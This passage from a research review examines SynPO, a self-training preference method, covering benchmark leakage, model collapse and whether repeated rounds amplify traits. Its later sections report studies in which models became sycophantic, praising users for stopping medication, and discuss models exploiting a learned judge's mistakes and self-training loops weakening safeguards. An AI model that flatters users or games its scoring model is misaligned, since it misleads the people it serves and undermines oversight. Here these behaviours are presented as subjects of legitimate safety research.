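Leakage could exaggerate SynPO's lead over Sampling-Ranking, whose answers never pass through a model trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's. It doesn't explain the lead over Self-Rewarding well, because Self-Rewarding trains on GPT-4 Turbo's answers directly and should benefit at least as much. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo itself, so a judge biased toward its own style might also lower the scores of SynPO's models. Scoring the same answers with an unrelated judge would be a simple way to check,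 but Dong and colleagues used only GPT-4 Turbo.

### Gains on tests without a judge

Benchmarks with fixed correct answers avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues report that SynPO raised Llama3's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six such tests, by 5.00 points and Mistral's by 3.19.

Most of that comes from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Llama3 gained 18.3 points on it and Mistral 15.8. Averaging the other five tests instead gives a gain of 2.33 points for Llama3 and 0.68 for Mistral. By the same calculation, Sampling-Ranking gains 1.90 and 1.24 points, so without TruthfulQA it does better than SynPO on Mistral. (The Sampling-Ranking figures are its best across rounds. SynPO's best Mistral round, the first, would bring it roughly level.)

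The results are a little better on six further tests, which cover areas such as Korean knowledge and toxic text. The average score rose by 3.00 points for Llama3 and 2.19 for Mistral, and SynPO scored about 0.4 points higher than the best alternative for both models.

Dong and colleagues explain the jump on TruthfulQA by noting that preference training and TruthfulQA both reward truthful answers, and that Meng and colleagues had already seen SimPO raise TruthfulQA scores. The Sampling-Ranking result partly supports this, since that method uses the same loss and raised Llama3's score from 45.4 to 59.8 without GPT-4 Turbo's answers. But the loss can't be the whole explanation. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared two Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained with SimPO. The one trained on UltraFeedback gained 12.2 points on TruthfulQA,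 while the one trained on its own generated data lost 2.1. With Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback lowered the score by 1.2 points and self-generated data raised it by 2.6.

The models may also have been trained on some of the test questions. Dong and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback, drew the seed prompts from UltraFeedback at random, and mention no step to remove test questions. A random 18,000 of the 61,000 prompts would contain about 30 percent of any TruthfulQA questions in the collection, so the seed data very probably included some, along with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them.

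Dong and colleagues checked for overlap by looking for any run of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a test item. For TruthfulQA, they found a match for about one question in 820 and concluded that there was no leakage. But they found exactly the same rate for all of UltraFeedback, which by their own account includes TruthfulQA questions. The check probably misses them because it joins each question to its answer options before searching. Many TruthfulQA questions have fewer than 13 words, so they can match only if the training text continues with the same options. This doesn't prove that exposure caused the gain, but it does make TruthfulQA weak evidence for SynPO, and the smaller averages without it are the safer measure of SynPO's wider benefits.

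### Training without a teacher

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve without outside help. The model wrote a request as a randomly chosen persona, wrote two answers and picked the better one. They then trained it with SimPO on 60,000 such pairs, using no seed answers and no separate scoring model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1 to 69.2 percent for Gemma-2-9B-it and from 22.9 to 33.3 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gemma's gains were also clear with other AI judges, including Qwen and Llama models.

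So a model can improve by this measure without a teacher, but Google and Meta had already tuned these two models extensively to follow instructions, whereas SynPO began with models that won about 6 percent of comparisons. The less capable of Yin and colleagues' two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also gained less from training without a teacher. It reached 53.7 percent when trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback, about 20 points more than the self-taught version. For Gemma the difference was only about 3 points.

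A weaker model seems to be limited by its ability to judge answers. When Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs it had judged itself, its win rate rose from 56.5 to 70.3 percent, as scored by a Qwen model. It still reached 67.3 percent when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, but only 58.4 percent when Gemma wrote them and Llama judged. SynPO's initial models had received less tuning than either of these, and SynPO does not use them as judges. Its standard for a better answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo's examples and from PairRM or ArmoRM.

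## Does repeating the loop compound errors?

Each model that SynPO produces writes the drafts for the next round's chosen answers, so a fault in one model can carry over to the next and might get worse. This could happen in three ways.

Model collapse is a loss of variety. A model trained on another model's output gets enough examples of the common kinds of answer but may get none of the rare ones. Suppose an unusual but correct explanation makes up 1 percent of a model's answers to a question. A sample of 100 answers will omit it about 37 percent of the time, and a successor that exactly fits a sample without it will never produce it. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, removes rare answers faster. Dong and colleagues generate prompts and answers at a temperature of 0.7, below the neutral value of 1.

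Errors by the scoring model could also build up. If PairRM scores a confident wrong solution above a hesitant right one, the filter keeps pairs that train the next model to write more confidently, and PairRM then gives that model's drafts high scores too.

Repeated rounds could amplify a habit such as flattery, even when every chosen answer is better than the rejected one, if the chosen answers show slightly more of that habit.

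### Model collapse and the reply to it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that generative models lose quality and variety when they train repeatedly on their own output, as Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that keeping real data alongside the synthetic data can prevent this.

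Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, express the difference with a simple mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) · human data + λ · model output

If λ is 1 in every round, the model ends up producing a single outcome. In a mixed loop, λ has to stay below a limit that depends on the task.

By a literal count, SynPO's preference training has λ at 1, since it uses no human-written answers. But every round also uses the seed answers and fresh keywords from the web. The seed answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, but what matters for drift is that they stay fixed. It is unknown whether this is enough to preserve variety. Dong and colleagues measured how varied the prompts are, but not whether the answers became more alike from round to round.

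The 2026 studies have moved on to a narrower question, which is what kinds of loop decline and how soon.

### Signs of strain in SynPO's results

Some of SynPO's scores stop rising or fall before the fourth round ends:

| Test and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B (%) | 2.0 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 24.1 | 22.8 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama3-8B (%) | 2.7 | 11.6 | 24.6 | 32.5 | 31.4 |
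| MT-Bench second answer, Mistral-7B | 5.65 | 6.41 | 6.65 | 6.82 | 6.69 |
| MT-Bench second answer, Llama3-8B | 5.36 | 6.65 | 7.30 | 7.34 | 7.04 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B (%) | 34.72 | 36.39 | 27.35 | 25.26 | 31.08 |
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B (%) | 51.93 | 56.10 | 56.25 | 55.27 | 55.72 |

The Arena-Hard declines are barely larger than the one-point noise that Yorke measured on a later version of the test, and both SynPO models were still gaining on AlpacaEval 2.0 in round four. These figures are as consistent with a plateau as with a decline. The MT-Bench changes could easily be chance.

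Mistral's GSM8K score fell 11 points between rounds one and three. This is harder to dismiss as chance, which should move the score by a few points at most on a test of about 1,300 problems. If Dong and colleagues are right that the weaker scoring model, PairRM, caused the drop, this is the clearest case in SynPO of a scoring model's errors harming the model being trained.

Two other results make it less clear that the loop was responsible. Training once on the UltraFeedback preference data, without the loop, also lowered GSM8K scores, to 32.83 percent for Mistral and 45.72 percent for Llama3. And Mistral regained almost six points in round four, although its training set still included every pair from the first three rounds. If errors were compounding, its score should have kept falling. Dong and colleagues also choose a new β for each round, which could explain some of the changes in score.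 Running Mistral with ArmoRM as its scoring model would test their explanation directly.

SynPO cites earlier work which found that preference training improves results on other tasks for only one or two rounds and can then make them worse. It reports similar behaviour on MathQA, another maths test, but argues that the improver's better answers delay the decline elsewhere. The experiments ran for only four rounds, so they don't show how long the delay lasts.

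### A direct test of trait amplification

In May 2026, Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran the experiment closest to SynPO's loop. They implanted a trait in a model, trained the model repeatedly on its own output, and measured whether the trait grew. The word "idempotent" in their title describes an operation that changes nothing further when repeated.

Their preference-training experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, and four traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, contempt for humanity, and harmful advice, such as to put an entire bonus into one start-up. They began with DPO on 100 pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer came from the initial model. In each later cycle, the latest model answered a new set of open-ended prompts. Its answers became the chosen ones, and the initial model's answers to the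 same prompts became the rejected ones. The main runs used between 40 and 160 pairs per cycle. GPT-4o-mini then rated, from 1 to 100, how strongly the model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait.

When each cycle continued training the latest model, the optimistic and mystical traits grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately and harmful advice hardly at all. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the optimistic models as coherent, although sentences became much shorter in one example that Roe and colleagues examined. The growth continued when they took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model.

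The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model, as SynPO's rounds do. Roe and colleagues show this for optimism and contempt for humanity, neither of which rose significantly above the initial model's level. Their explanation is that continued training moves the model further in the same direction from where the last cycle left it, while a restarted model has to cover the whole distance again.

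Optimism increased despite restarts in only one setup, in which Roe and colleagues used 600 pairs per cycle and held the learning rate constant. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and they normally reduced it over each cycle. In the main text, they call the increase amplification but add that the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. In the appendix, they describe only a slight increase and a generally stable level.

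The exception suggests a less reassuring explanation of the main result: restarting may have prevented growth only by keeping the training short. A restarted model gets one cycle's worth of training, while a continued model accumulates training from every cycle. With so few pairs, the restarted models barely acquired the trait, so there was little to amplify. Giving them as much total training as the continued models would test this explanation.

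This matters for SynPO because its rounds are much larger, and it differs from the restarted loop in other ways too:

| | Restarted DPO loop | SynPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | Latest model's own | Improver's rewrites of the latest model's drafts |
| Rejected answers | Initial model's | Initial model's |
| Seed answers | Used before the first repeat only | Used every round to train a new improver |
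| Outside scoring model | None | PairRM or ArmoRM |
| New pairs each time | 40 to 600 | 10,000 |
| Earlier pairs | Discarded | Kept |
| Loss | DPO | SimPO |

The improver could counteract traits that the seed answers lack. If the latest model had become flattering, for example, the improver's training examples would pair flattering drafts with plainer replacements. The improver would not counteract habits that the seed answers share, such as giving a lot of detail. Keeping earlier pairs should also slow any drift, because only a quarter of the pairs in round four are new.

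The size of SynPO's training set and its choice of loss are reasons to think errors could compound. Even the first round uses over 16 times as many pairs as the exceptional case, and SimPO, its loss, has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed how much a single pass of preference training can exaggerate a difference.

SynPO's published win rates provide a rough check on one trait, answer length. A raw win rate above the length-controlled one suggests that a model's answers are longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral's raw rate started 3.0 points below its length-controlled rate, rose to 2.0 points above it after round one, and then stayed 2.0 to 2.4 points above it. Llama3's gap grew more gradually, to 2.9 points in round three, then fell to 1.5. Neither pattern looks like runaway growth, but the gap also depends on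 the win rate itself, and Dong and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

Roe and colleagues acknowledge that 12 questions per trait cannot capture every way a trait might appear, and that results from small datasets may not hold at larger scale. They also count a rise as amplification only if it reaches 15 points in the fourth cycle or later, so a slow drift over a few rounds could fall below that threshold.

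### Loops that improve and then decline

Other studies from 2026 followed self-training for longer and found that early progress often reversed.

The most dramatic case is in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026). Lin, at Meta, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward depended only on whether the code worked. In one run, the success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The pattern recurred when Lin chained ten stages of 20 steps, each starting from the previous stage's final model. Over five runs, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at an average success rate of 11.8 percent and a 3-billion-parameter model at 4.9 percent. A rule that stopped each stage soon after its peak and started the next from the best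 checkpoint raised the larger model's average to 22.2 percent over three runs.

This loop does not closely resemble SynPO, since it has no preference pairs and never returns to the initial model. But one of Lin's tests suggests why restarting could help. A new 20-step stage finished at 81 percent when it started from the step-50 model, but at zero when it started from the step-150 model. The damage was in the model's weights, which SynPO discards after each round, though it keeps bad pairs in its training set.

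*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six loops over 15 rounds on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved and then declined. Accuracy averaged 47.15 percent across the loops' best rounds and 39.01 percent at round 15. SPIN, the loop most like SynPO, trains on preference pairs. It peaked at 47.55 percent in round seven and ended at 37.41 percent.

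None of the six had passed its peak by round four, where SynPO's results end, so four rounds of improvement don't rule out a later decline. The timing may not carry over to SynPO, since these were maths tasks with right and wrong answers, and in Wang and colleagues' formal account each round continues from the previous model. In Zeng and colleagues' rerun of SynPO with DPO, scores had already slipped by the second round.

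The variety of answers also fell. Wang and colleagues took eight solutions per problem from the simplest of the six loops, on 500 problems outside the training set. Between the loop's best round and round 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution dropped from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, and the average number of different correct approaches fell from 2.64 to 1.41. Lin cites earlier work by Ting Wu and colleagues in which repeated SFT and DPO, which is closer to SynPO's training, raised accuracy on the first attempt but made outputs less varied. A rising benchmark score can therefore hide a loss of variety.

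Wang and colleagues propose a way to see the decline coming. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how poorly it predicts the next round's text:

information gain = average loss on new round − average loss on previous round

The loss is the mean negative log-probability per token. Suppose it is 2.0 on the old text and 2.3 on the new. The difference of 0.3, called the gain, means the new round contains patterns the small model has not learned. A gain near zero means the loop is mostly repeating itself. In all six loops, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive low-gain rounds, which requires no test answers, gave an average accuracy of 46.32 percent, close to that of the best possible stopping point.

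They also argue that a closed loop must eventually run out of useful information. If neither the generated data nor the training process draws on anything outside the model, the next model cannot contain more information about the target ability than the current one. Accuracy can still rise for a while, because if a model sometimes gives good answers, training can make it give them more reliably.

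SynPO uses teacher models and outside reward models, so the argument about closed loops doesn't apply to it directly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows both in its definition of self-improvement, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision. But outside information doesn't always prevent decline. The simplest loop in the study by Wang and colleagues checked its answers against the correct ones and still lost more accuracy than any of the others.

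SynPO's outside help, the 18,000 seed answers and the scoring model, also stays the same in every round, though new keywords supply new subjects. Measuring the information gain of SynPO's answers separately from that of its prompts would show whether later rounds still add anything. The prompts would probably look new even if the answers had become repetitive.

None of these studies tests whether a learned scoring model's errors build up. Lin's reward came from running code, and Wang and colleagues used correct answers or majority votes. They note that a learned judge could bring back the familiar problem of models exploiting its mistakes. Mistral's drop on GSM8K is still the most relevant evidence on whether such errors build up, but it is ambiguous.

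### Safety over repeated rounds

Dong and colleagues report only two results that bear on safety, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. On ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, Llama3's score rose in every round, from 68.83 to 75.18 percent. Mistral's rose from 60.11 to 63.40 percent, with most of the gain in round four. But a model that gets better at recognizing hateful text won't necessarily refuse to write it. TruthfulQA is also weak evidence, because it may overlap with the seed data.

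The paper reports no test of whether the models refuse harmful requests, or whether they refuse less often over the rounds. SynPO could plausibly make refusals more or less common. Suppose a generated prompt asks how to obtain a prescription drug illegally, and the initial model refuses. The improver's instructions call for comprehensive detail, so it might replace the refusal with a full answer. If the scoring model preferred that answer, the pair would train the next model not to refuse. But if the seed answers include refusals by GPT-4 Turbo, the improver might learn to refuse more often.

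Evidence of safety decline in other self-training loops is limited. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study, with the same lead author, in which an isolated group of AI agents gradually lost its safety training as it evolved. They also cite a study in which Bingyu Yan and colleagues found that the experiences an agent accumulates can together weaken its safeguards. Both studies examined agents, which are quite different from a chat model that restarts every round.

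The SFT experiments by Roe and colleagues offer a more relevant warning. In a few runs, sycophancy grew and stayed high through the sixth cycle, even though each cycle restarted from the initial model. The resulting models fluently praised users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Such runs were rare and hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues repeated the sycophancy runs 40 times, retraining the seeded model with a new random seed each time, none showed amplification.
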